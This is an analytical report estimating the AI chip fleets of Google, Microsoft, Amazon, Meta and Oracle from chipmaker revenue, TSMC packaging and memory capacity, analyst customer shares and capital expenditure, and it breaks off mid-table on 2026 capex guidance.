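The word "orders" makes the ownership of these chips sound clearer than it is. Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. A later article, The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*, puts Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with Broadcom at $161 billion and doesn't explain the difference. Outsiders estimating ownership could reasonably assign leased chips either to Anthropic or to the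 company that leases them out.

Anthropic plans much larger TPU deployments, with another 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 more in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. These will be v8i chips, so the 1,700-watt figure doesn't apply to them.

### Amazon's Trainium

Outsiders have no supplier revenue figure for Amazon comparable to Broadcom's, because Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and pays outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip for only part of the design work. The best evidence is Amazon's statement on 5 February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", or about 920,000 H100e.

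Amazon said on its earnings call that it had landed "over 1.4 million" chips, so the true number may be slightly higher. "Landed" could mean delivered or already working. The figure also seems to be for early February rather than the end of December. Epoch still uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of about 10% either way.

Epoch got its earlier figure of 2.5 million by extrapolating from Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. A Morgan Stanley forecast from February 2025, based on factory capacity, came closer. It predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million.

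Epoch estimates about 390,000 chips for the first quarter of 2026, with an error of 30% either way. It gets this figure by extending the growth of 2025, when its quarterly estimate rose from 210,000 chips in the first quarter to 335,000 in the fourth. Epoch treats all of the chips as Trainium2s and has no separate volume estimate for the Trainium3, although Amazon had already begun to produce it. Morgan Stanley forecast about 180,000 Trainium3s for 2025, but it did so ten months before Amazon made the chip generally available.

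Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, are even harder to count. A SemiAnalysis chart implies about 200,000 for 2024, while an Omdia estimate implies about a million. The gap matters less than its size suggests because each older chip is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. Even a million would make up around a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's custom chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price, Amazon gets 250,000 chips for $1 billion, or about 165,000 H100e. The same money buys 40,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Dividing Amazon's total chip spending by Nvidia's prices would therefore greatly underestimate its computing power.

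### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, according to Epoch. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, enough to buy about 370,000 chips at the price of a v5e, Google's cheapest recent TPU. This is only a rough check, because the price of an MTIA is unknown and some of the money may have paid for design work or networking. Meta's numbers may grow, since Wheatley reports that Tan said in September 2026 he expected production shipments of an MTIA for running models and recommending content at scale.

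There is not even a rough count of Microsoft's Maia chips. Epoch says only that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon. Its ownership figures leave out both companies' custom chips, so they understate how many chips each company holds, in Meta's case by up to several hundred thousand. The shortfall is probably smaller when measured in H100e if the chips are slow and cheap.

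### Wafers, packaging and memory as a ceiling

All these counts have to fit within what the factories can make. TSMC etches processor dies onto silicon wafers 30 centimetres across and cuts them out. It then mounts the dies and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a connecting layer called an interposer, using a packaging process called CoWoS. A shortage of dies, packaging or HBM limits the number of finished chips.

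Epoch separately estimates the supply of dies, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For dies, it divides TSMC's revenue from its most advanced wafers by a price of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch relies on industry reports, which put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it totaled about 645,000 wafers for 2025. For HBM, Epoch starts from the memory makers' own sales and uses a figure of $35 billion for the world market.

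Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only 10% of advanced wafers. Packaging was the tightest limit early in the year, when the four companies needed 99% of capacity. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the constraint as Nvidia moved to chips with more HBM. By the last quarter, the four companies were using 97% of the world's HBM.

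Memory supply puts a simple upper limit on the GPU count for that quarter. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes of HBM, which cost $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. The quarter's entire HBM supply was worth about $11.2 billion, enough for 2.6 million B300s if none had gone to other chips, so an estimate of 3 million GPUs would have been hard to believe. The 1.44 million Nvidia GPUs in the worked example for early 2026 would have needed about $5.5 billion of memory at the same price, or half of that supply.

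The limit is much weaker for a single designer. About 13% of the CoWoS capacity in 2025, or 84,000 wafers, went to companies outside the four or stayed idle. Google's TPUs used about 81,000 wafers, so the true number of TPUs could be twice Epoch's count without the total exceeding TSMC's packaging capacity.

### From CoWoS wafers to finished chips

The conversion for one type of chip is:

finished chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × share that survive packaging

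Epoch assigns 81,000 wafers to Google for 2025. If a wafer holds 25 packages on average and 97% of them are usable, Google gets 81,000 × 25 × 0.97, or about 1.96 million TPUs. The 97% is the middle of Epoch's 95 to 99% range for this type of packaging. The 25 is an assumption that fits Epoch's count of roughly 2 million TPUs a year, so the example illustrates the method but does not confirm the count.

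The number of packages per wafer depends mainly on the size of the interposer, which has to hold every die and memory stack. Fewer packages fit on a wafer when chips are larger and have more memory. At 16 packages per wafer, the same 81,000 wafers would yield only 1.26 million chips. A factory count therefore also depends on the mix of chip generations.

Epoch calculated its 81,000 wafers from its own estimate of TPU sales, so outside figures are a better test. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025. JP Morgan estimates 96,000, which would mean 2.3 million chips on the same assumptions. A count of 4 million TPUs for that year would be hard to reconcile with either figure, though neither proves Epoch right.

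Only a factory count includes unsold chips, which can make a large difference to the total. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, export controls left Nvidia with $1.9 billion of unsold H20s, a chip made for China. Epoch estimates that this was another 600,000 to 700,000 chips. A factory count also includes chips earlier than a sales count does, because a chip typically enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold. Two-thirds of the chips sold in one quarter therefore entered packaging in the quarter before.

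Analysts usually divide TSMC's packaging capacity by the company that designs or orders the chips. JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 wafers covers all of Broadcom, so it may include Meta's chips as well as Google's, which could explain part of the gap with Epoch's figure. By mid-2026, Broadcom's wafers were also going into TPUs for Anthropic and Jalapeño chips for OpenAI. Even a perfect count of TPUs wouldn't show how many Google kept for its own work and how many it rented out. Epoch's estimate for Nvidia is 377,000 wafers in 2025, and the GPUs made from them could have gone to Microsoft, Meta or any neocloud.

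## Customer shares from company filings and market research

Revenue and factory supply data give only a total for each chip designer. To estimate how many Nvidia chips Microsoft or Meta bought, estimators also need each customer's share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia publishes shares only for groups of customers and for a few large buyers that it doesn't name. Shares for named companies come from outside analysts, mainly at Omdia and Bloomberg.

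### Nvidia's unnamed large customers

In the fiscal year to January 2026, one customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue and another for 14%, according to *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's annual report. In the following quarter, three customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16%, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). These are direct customers, the companies that Nvidia bills, which include server makers and distributors as well as some cloud companies and AI developers. They are therefore not necessarily Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If Microsoft buys Nvidia GPUs inside a Dell server, Dell is the direct customer and Microsoft is an indirect one.

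Nvidia reported that its largest direct customer accounted for 12% of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025, while Bloomberg's analysts estimated Microsoft's share at 19%. If the estimate is right, Microsoft bought at least a third of its Nvidia hardware through other companies. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's three largest direct customers together spent about $44 billion, but Nvidia earned only $37.9 billion from all hyperscalers combined, so at least one of the three was not a hyperscaler.

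The 22% customer is harder to identify. It spent about $47.5 billion, more than the $42.3 billion from all customers with headquarters in Taiwan, which seems to rule out the big Taiwanese server manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of data-centre revenue in 2025, or about $41 billion, including what it bought through server makers. That is also less than this customer spent. The customer may be an American company that buys for several others, or it may be Microsoft, if Epoch's estimate is about 15% too low.

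Nvidia traces some chips past the first sale, estimating that 76% of the data-centre revenue from its Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The estimate is by region, so it doesn't show which American companies received the chips.

### "About half" of a changing group

The share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from large cloud companies or hyperscalers is more useful for estimating fleets. Nvidia has often given this figure on its earnings calls. It has stayed near half since 2024, but Nvidia has changed the group of companies it covers. The list of companies in the table is based on Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's statements up to January 2026.

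| Quarter ending | Share of data-centre revenue | Nvidia's term | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Roughly 45% | Cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| April 2025 | Just under 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| July 2025 | About 50% | Large cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
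| January 2026 | Slightly over 50% | Hyperscalers | The four and Meta |
| April 2026 | 50% ($37.9 billion) | Hyperscale | Probably the four and Meta |
| July 2026 | 55% ($48.7 billion) | Hyperscale | Probably the four and Meta |
| October 2026 | 56% ($60.1 billion) | Hyperscale | Probably the four and Meta |

Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre hardware but is not a large cloud provider. If the four cloud companies make up 50%, adding Meta brings the five hyperscalers to about 60%. The "slightly over 50%" of January 2026 was therefore a fall in the five companies' share, although it looks like a small rise.

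Epoch AI assumes that these percentages include indirect purchases. Nvidia gives them to show investors how varied its customers are, and counting only direct purchases would make the company look much less dependent on hyperscalers than it is.

Nvidia's new dollar figures, which separate large cloud companies from its other data-centre customers (Fortune, 2026), don't fit its earlier statements well. Its restated revenue for the quarter to April 2025 includes $17.6 billion from hyperscalers out of $39.1 billion, or 45%. At the time, Nvidia said that large cloud companies alone made up just under 50%. Including Meta in the new category should have raised the share, so the category either covers fewer companies than it appears to or leaves out some of their purchases.

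Nvidia's growth rates allow the same calculation for two later quarters. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue from the other data-centre customers rose by 138% to $40.3 billion, so it was $16.9 billion a year earlier. That leaves hyperscalers with 59% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware imply a share of 69% in the quarter to October 2025. The hyperscalers' share therefore rose from 45% to 69% in six months, then fell to slightly over 50% in the next three months if the old and new figures are comparable. These swings make a full-year share much safer to use than a share for one quarter. Over the whole fiscal year, the share averages about 57%, close to Epoch's estimate of "over 55%".

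Even Nvidia has trouble predicting how its revenue will split between hyperscalers and other customers. In August 2026 it expected the next quarter's growth to come mainly from other customers, but revenue from hyperscalers grew by 23% and revenue from other customers by 18%.

Neoclouds buy much of the other half. Sales to carmakers, banks, manufacturers and health companies for their own premises were $15 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 5% of data-centre revenue. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects made up 15% in 2025, but most of them buy through regional neoclouds. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, so they use a larger share of Nvidia's chips than they buy.

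Nvidia also expects about a quarter of its business in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027 to come from AI labs it supports financially. This share overlaps with the other categories, because a lab can get its chips through a hyperscaler or a neocloud.

### Omdia's counts

Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, more than twice Meta's 224,000. It put Amazon at 196,000, Google at 169,000 and Oracle at 125,000. The trade publication DCD gives a figure of about 200,000 for xAI and Tesla together. Omdia also estimated purchases for the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, whose purchases included the less powerful H20.

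Omdia's analysts work from companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. Capital spending and server shipments both cover far more than Nvidia GPUs, so the analysts must have used judgement to isolate the GPUs. Comparing Omdia's counts with capital spending is not an independent test, because the counts are partly based on that spending. Nvidia declined to comment on the counts, according to *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024).

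In January 2024, Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia's estimate of its purchases. Meta never confirmed whether it reached that number, so it may have bought fewer than planned, or Omdia may have missed some of its purchases.

Omdia's figures for in-house chips look less reliable. It estimated that in 2024 Google and Meta each deployed about 1.5 million of their own chips, Amazon deployed 1.3 million and Microsoft deployed about 200,000 Maias. Its Google figure is a quarter below Epoch's estimate of roughly 2 million TPUs. The Meta figure is hard to believe. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom that year, which would come to less than $660 per chip, while even the cheap TPU v5e costs at least $950 to make. Either Meta's MTIA chip is much cheaper than any TPU, or Omdia's count is far too high. The possible overcount is also a reason for caution about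 Omdia's Maia figure, which has no comparable check.

### Did the 2023 figures cover a quarter or a year?

Omdia estimated earlier that Meta and Microsoft had bought as many as 150,000 H100s each, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent 50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. These figures almost certainly cover the whole year, but they have caused confusion because the article is about Nvidia's quarter to October 2023, which makes them look like one quarter's purchases.

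The six companies' purchases add up to 500,000 H100s. Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly half a million A100s and H100s combined in that quarter. If the purchase figures cover only that quarter, the six companies would have bought all of them, leaving none for server makers' other clients or for neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

A comparison with 2024 also favours the annual reading. Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers in 2024 were more than triple the number it bought in 2023, according to the NZ Herald, so it bought fewer than about 162,000 in 2023. If it had bought 150,000 in a single quarter, it could have bought no more than about 12,000 in the other three combined.

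Omdia published its estimates before the end of 2023, so an annual figure must have been partly a forecast. Anyone who mistook the 150,000 for a quarterly figure would credit Microsoft with 600,000 H100s for the year, four times too many.

### Putting Omdia and Bloomberg on one scale

Omdia counts GPUs, while Bloomberg's analysts estimate each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips. In January 2025 they put Microsoft at 19%, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. Epoch AI converts both sets into shares of data-centre revenue. For Microsoft the steps are:

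- Omdia's counts for the five hyperscalers add up to 1,199,000 GPUs, and Microsoft's 485,000 are 40.5% of them.
- Epoch assumes that the five brought in 45% of Nvidia's total revenue. This is slightly more than Bloomberg's total of 41.4%, which leaves out Oracle. Microsoft's part is 40.5% × 45% = 18.2%.
- Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. If hyperscalers bought no gaming chips, Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was 18.2% ÷ 0.88 = 20.7%.
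- Bloomberg's figure needs only the last step: 19% ÷ 0.88 = 21.6%.

| Company | From Omdia, 2024 | From Bloomberg, 2024 | Epoch's estimate, 2024 | Epoch's estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.7% | 21.6% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.6% | 10.6% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8.4% | 8.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 7.2% | 6.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5.3% | No estimate | About 5% | 7–8% |

The two sources seem to agree closely partly because Epoch chose the 45% to match Bloomberg, so Omdia's counts can confirm only the ratios between companies. Microsoft bought 2.2 times as much as Meta on Omdia's figures and 2.0 times as much on Bloomberg's. The ratio of Microsoft to Google is less certain, at 2.9 on Omdia's figures and 3.4 on Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's analysts also changed their ranking of the smaller buyers, placing Google ahead of Amazon in August 2024 and Amazon ahead of Google five months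 later.

Omdia's counts imply a lower combined share for the hyperscalers. The 1.2 million GPUs it counted are 44% of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold in 2024, while the converted shares add up to 51%. The conversion therefore gives each hyperscaler about 15% more chips than Omdia counted. For Microsoft, it gives about 560,000 Hoppers instead of 485,000.

### Estimates for 2025 and after

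Epoch estimated the 2025 shares by adjusting the 2024 figures. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle had a combined share of about 42%. Nvidia said that large cloud companies made up about 50% for most of 2025, so some of the four must have gained share. Epoch raised the shares of Amazon, Google and Oracle, and also raised Meta's because of its capital spending. For the quarter to January 2026, when Nvidia reported a lower share for the hyperscalers, Epoch reduced all five companies' shares to a combined 53%.

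Press reports of orders give a rough minimum for a customer's share of Nvidia's sales. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Some of them cancelled or delayed orders because the racks overheated, but they presumably also bought other Nvidia products. Epoch considers a share of 5% or less unlikely for Amazon or Google. It also considers a share as high as 15% unlikely, because both companies were installing more of their own chips. Even within that range, a company with a true share of 6% would own a third fewer of that year's Nvidia chips than the 9% estimate implies.

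On a call in August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs over the following two years, averaging 250,000 per quarter. If Nvidia was again counting dies, the number would be half that. This seems unlikely, because Nvidia equated 4.25 gigawatts with about 1.5 million GPUs on the same call, or roughly 2,800 watts each. If those were dies, a package would need about 5,700 watts, more than twice what a B300 and its share of the server and network equipment draw.

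Nvidia would have to sell about 2.8 million GPUs a quarter for 250,000 to be 9% of its sales. That is nearly twice the 1.44 million in the worked example for early 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had already grown by 43% between that quarter and the quarter ending in October. Whether Amazon's share is rising depends on how much Nvidia's total sales grow by 2028, and on how much of that growth comes from higher prices.

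### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

A customer that accounts for 21% of a chipmaker's revenue buys 21% of its chips only if all customers pay the same price. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers, so they get more chips per dollar. Epoch AI adjusts for this price difference in its calculations.

Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P × (1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays P. The average price is:

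h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h × d)

An estimator who divides a hyperscaler's spending by this average price gets too few chips, because the hyperscaler paid less. The correction is the average price divided by the hyperscaler's price:

P × (1 − h × d) ÷ [P × (1 − d)] = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, the result is:

- 5% discount: (1 − 0.025) ÷ 0.95 = 1.026
- 10% discount: (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

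The correction adds about 3 to 6% to a hyperscaler's chip count and subtracts 2.5 to 5% from the count of a customer who pays full price. It shrinks as h, the hyperscalers' share of chips, grows, because the average price moves closer to what hyperscalers pay. Nvidia discloses a share of revenue rather than of chips, but using the revenue share for h changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

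If Microsoft had 21% of sales in the quarter to April 2026, its part of the 1.44 million GPUs would be about 302,000. Correcting for the discount raises that to between 310,000 and 319,000. An error of two percentage points in Microsoft's share would change the count by 29,000, more than the discount does.

Chips made for China can also matter more. American hyperscalers don't buy the H20 or its predecessors, but Epoch estimates their purchases of Nvidia's other chips from their share of all data-centre revenue. Suppose hyperscalers account for half of all revenue and China-only chips for a tenth. The hyperscalers' share of revenue from the other chips is then 50 ÷ 90, or 56%, so using 50% would undercount their purchases by a tenth. This error has become small. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales of H200s to customers in China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, and those H200s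 were the standard chip rather than a China-only version.

### AMD's buyers

Outsiders have much less data to compare for AMD. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024 and Microsoft bought 96,000, according to the NZ Herald. Epoch AI relies mainly on 2024 estimates of this kind to divide AMD's chips among owners.

By Omdia's counts, Meta and Microsoft together bought 269,000 MI300Xs. That is between 57% and 87% of the total implied by AMD's revenue, depending on the price per chip. Omdia's counts are therefore consistent with AMD's revenue across that price range, but the revenue doesn't confirm them.

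The split between Nvidia and AMD matters most for Meta. According to Omdia, AMD supplied 44% of the Nvidia and AMD chips that Meta bought in 2024, compared with 17% for Microsoft. An estimate that covered only Nvidia would miss nearly half of these Meta purchases.

Epoch applies the 2024 split to 2025 and warns that this adds uncertainty. A company that bought many MI300Xs may not have bought the same share of the MI350 series that followed.

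## Capital expenditure as a check on who bought what

Epoch's estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's hardware in 2025 are mostly adjusted versions of analysts' figures for 2024. Capital expenditure offers a separate check, because every hyperscaler publishes its total each quarter. If Microsoft bought 21% of Nvidia's data-centre hardware, the cost has to fit within Microsoft's capital expenditure and leave enough for buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers.

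### What capex includes and leaves out

A hyperscaler's capex covers land, buildings, cooling and all kinds of servers, and none of the five companies says how much of it goes to AI. Meta came closest in early 2025, when it said most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. But the core business includes the AI systems that choose posts and advertisements, so, as Epoch AI notes, the remark doesn't put clear limits on estimates of what Meta spends on AI chips.

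The companies also treat finance leases differently. A finance lease works much like buying equipment on credit. Suppose a company takes a finance lease on $1 billion of servers and repays it evenly over five years. Under the definitions Epoch AI lists, Microsoft would add the full $1 billion to its capex when the lease begins. Meta would add about $200 million a year, because it counts only the repayments. Alphabet and Oracle would add nothing, because they report only cash spent on property and equipment.

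To compare the companies' capex, Epoch AI adds cash spending and new finance leases from their official filings instead of using their headline figures. On this measure, the five hyperscalers' combined capex grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 66 to 78%). It reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*.

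Even this measure excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals. A company that rents its data-centre buildings can therefore spend a much larger share of its capex on chips than one that builds them. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, Kim puts the leases that Microsoft has signed but that have not yet begun at $329 billion.

Capex can also be reported in a different quarter from the one in which the chips arrive. A company pays for land and construction months before the first server arrives. Microsoft's capex includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle count equipment when they pay for it. Nvidia may have recorded the sale even earlier. Comparing capex with chips over a full year is therefore safer than comparing them over a single quarter.

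### Testing the shares for Microsoft and Meta

The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for their AI computing. Epoch AI calculates what part of each company's capex must have gone to Nvidia if the analysts' shares are right:

Nvidia's part of capex = company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue × that revenue ÷ company's capex

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $194 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026. With Epoch AI's rounded capex figures for calendar 2025, the results are:

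| Company | Assumed share of Nvidia's revenue | Implied spending | Capex | Nvidia's part of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | $41 billion | $110 billion | 37% |
| Meta | 11% | $21 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
| Meta | 13% | $25 billion | $72 billion | 35% |
| Meta | 14% | $27 billion | $72 billion | 38% |

Nvidia's part of both companies' capex rose quickly in 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025. Meta's spending on Nvidia hardware would have grown by 68%, the same as Nvidia's revenue, while Meta's total capex grew faster than that. The annual figures above are too rounded to show the fall.

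Epoch AI considered a fall in the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia implausible, since AI was presumably why Meta's capex was growing so fast. With a Meta share of 13 to 14%, that fraction rises slightly instead, so Epoch raised its estimate of the share for 2025 to about 13%. Microsoft's trend looked reasonable with a share of 21%, so Epoch left that estimate unchanged.

The argument assumes that Nvidia's share of Meta's capex should have kept rising. It could have fallen for a while if Meta was constructing buildings for the following year's chips or buying more from AMD. Epoch also used a rougher model to estimate Nvidia spending directly from capex. That model attributed 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Meta, the share Epoch had rejected as too low, and 18% to Microsoft.

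Epoch considers these results consistent with the analysts' shares but has not yet built a full model. Using a share of 11% instead of 13% lowers Meta's estimated Nvidia purchases for the year by about 15%. Capex can't show which of the two is right, but it can rule out larger errors. At a share of 25%, Nvidia purchases would have taken up two-thirds of Meta's capex. At 5%, they would have taken up only 13%, less than half the previous year's proportion.

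### Why the test is weaker for Google and Amazon

Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, yet analysts think it bought less from Nvidia. Google's spending on TPUs can explain why. The chips themselves cost $12 to $13 billion, and Epoch AI thinks total TPU-related capex, including servers and buildings, was probably several times higher. That total would be well above the $18 billion gap.

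"Several times" is consistent with a wide range of spending on Nvidia chips. Google had about $65 billion left for everything else if TPU-related capex was twice the cost of the chips, and about $40 billion if it was four times the cost. If 35% of the remainder went to Nvidia, as in Meta's case, Google would account for 7 to 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch's estimate of 9% falls in that range, but so do shares that would give Google a fifth fewer chips or a third more than Epoch estimates.

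Amazon has the highest capex of the five, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Amazon received roughly 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, which cost only about $4.4 billion at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 each. An error of a few billion dollars in the estimate of retail spending could therefore hide the whole year's Trainium2 production.

### Oracle's share

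Omdia's count for 2024 is the only analyst estimate of Oracle's purchases that Epoch AI found, so capex matters more for Oracle than for the other four companies. Oracle spent about $7 billion on capex in each of 2022 and 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. The last figure is about half of Meta's, which would suggest that Oracle accounts for roughly 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

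Epoch set the share at 7 to 8% instead, mainly because Oracle leases its data centres. Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment and that it pays nothing on a lease until the finished building is handed over. Its capex has also grown about fivefold since before ChatGPT, compared with three- to fourfold at the other hyperscalers, which suggests that AI makes up a larger share of Oracle's capex than of theirs. But Oracle said that services other than AI were also driving its cloud growth.

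A share of 7.5% comes to about $14.6 billion, or 42% of Oracle's capex. That is higher than Microsoft's 37%, as expected for a company that leases its buildings. Based on Oracle's remark, the share could be even larger. If $30 billion of the $35 billion went to equipment, Nvidia received only about half of that equipment spending, and the rest had to cover ordinary servers, storage, other suppliers' parts and the server makers' margins.

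Epoch AI also checked Oracle's share against a single site. Oracle buys the chips for the Stargate campus built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. By September 2025, Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 250,000 H100e. A share of 7 to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year, so about half would have gone to Abilene. That seems reasonable for Oracle's largest data-centre project and its largest cloud customer, though the comparison doesn't account for the delay between buying chips and installing them.

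### The reported $40 billion order for Abilene

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. According to Epoch AI, racks of GB200s typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU even with networking:

400,000 GPUs × $50,000 = $20 billion

The reported sum is therefore at least twice what the chip count implies. Epoch values an earlier reported order by Google, also for 400,000 GB200s, at about $15 billion.

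The two numbers imply different chip counts. A $40 billion purchase would be 1.08 million GPUs, or 2.7 million H100e, at $37,000 each, the middle of Epoch's price range for a B200. The reported count of 400,000 GPUs is about 1 million H100e. The lower count fits Oracle's capex better, since $40 billion is more than the company's total capex in the four quarters to November 2025. That sum would also be about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, as much as Microsoft's share.

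Epoch AI suggests that the sum may include a later expansion of the campus or equipment other than computers. Alternatively, the report may have counted two-GPU modules, in which case the order would be for 800,000 GPUs and would cost exactly $40 billion at $50,000 per GPU. But that many GPUs would need around 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, nearly three times what Epoch estimates for the site in March 2026. Oracle had not finished installing even 400,000 GPUs by April 2026, so neither 400,000 nor 800,000 should be counted in an estimate of its fleet at the end of 2025.

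### Making the shares add up

The shares also have to agree with Nvidia's own statements, which imply that the five hyperscalers made up about 60% of its data-centre revenue for most of 2025. According to Epoch AI, capex suggests that Microsoft, Meta and Oracle bought Nvidia hardware in a ratio of roughly 3 to 2 to 1, with Oracle somewhat higher. Subtracting their shares gives what remains for Google and Amazon:

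60% − 21% − 13% − 7.5% = 18.5%, or about 9% each

Google's and Amazon's shares are therefore partly what is left after subtracting the other three, so errors in those three carry over into them. Using the 18% and 11% from Epoch's direct model of capex would leave 23.5%, or nearly 12% each.

The equal split is also uncertain. Bloomberg's last estimate gave Amazon a third more than Google, and dividing the 18.5% in that proportion would give Amazon 10.6% and Google 7.9%. Epoch AI acknowledges one or both may have cut back on Nvidia chips as they installed more of their own. It doubts that Google cut back much, partly because an industry analyst said Google had too few TPUs to fill its data centres and had to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

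### What each hyperscaler owned at the end of 2025

Applying these shares to Nvidia's sales since 2022 and adding AMD and in-house chips gives the fleets below. The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's model. Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximate readings of Epoch's ownership chart in an article on longform.social.

| Company | H100e owned | 90% interval | Main chips |
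|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | TPUs 3.73 million, Nvidia 1.23 million |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | Roughly 2.7–4.5 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | Roughly 2.1–3.0 million | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | Nvidia 1.84 million, AMD 0.46 million |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | Roughly 0.8–1.3 million | Nvidia |

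The ranges marked "roughly" use the relative width of Epoch AI's interval for Meta's Nvidia chips (23% below the median to 29% above it), but they are not Epoch's own estimates. Amazon's range is narrower because the company disclosed its Trainium2 count. Oracle's should probably be wider, since Epoch is less sure of Oracle's share. The longform.social article attributes about half of Amazon's computing power to AMD. This must be a mistake for Nvidia, because Epoch knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon.

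Google's lead is fairly secure. Amazon and Meta are too close to rank, and a two-percentage-point change in Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 revenue would noticeably change the gap between them. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, ranked just below Oracle with about 850,000 H100e, including chips it had bought but not yet installed.

The five companies' fleets add up to about 14.3 million H100e, or 71% of the world total of 20 million. Epoch AI also gives 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. In another post, Epoch AI gave about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The million H100e that Epoch counted twice until April 2026 could explain most of the difference between 71% and two-thirds, since 14.3 million is 68% of 21 million.

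The hyperscalers own only about 60% of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Their share of the world total is higher because Google and Amazon own all the TPUs and Trainiums sold through 2025. The ranking by chips differs from the ranking by capex, in which Amazon was first and Google third. At the prices in the earlier sections, $1 billion buys about 190,000 H100e of Google's TPUv7 but only 58,000 H100e of Nvidia's B300, excluding servers and networking.

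### What capex implies for 2026

The companies' guidance to investors in July 2026 gives the following totals for the calendar year, according to *Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026* (2026):

| Company | Capex guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
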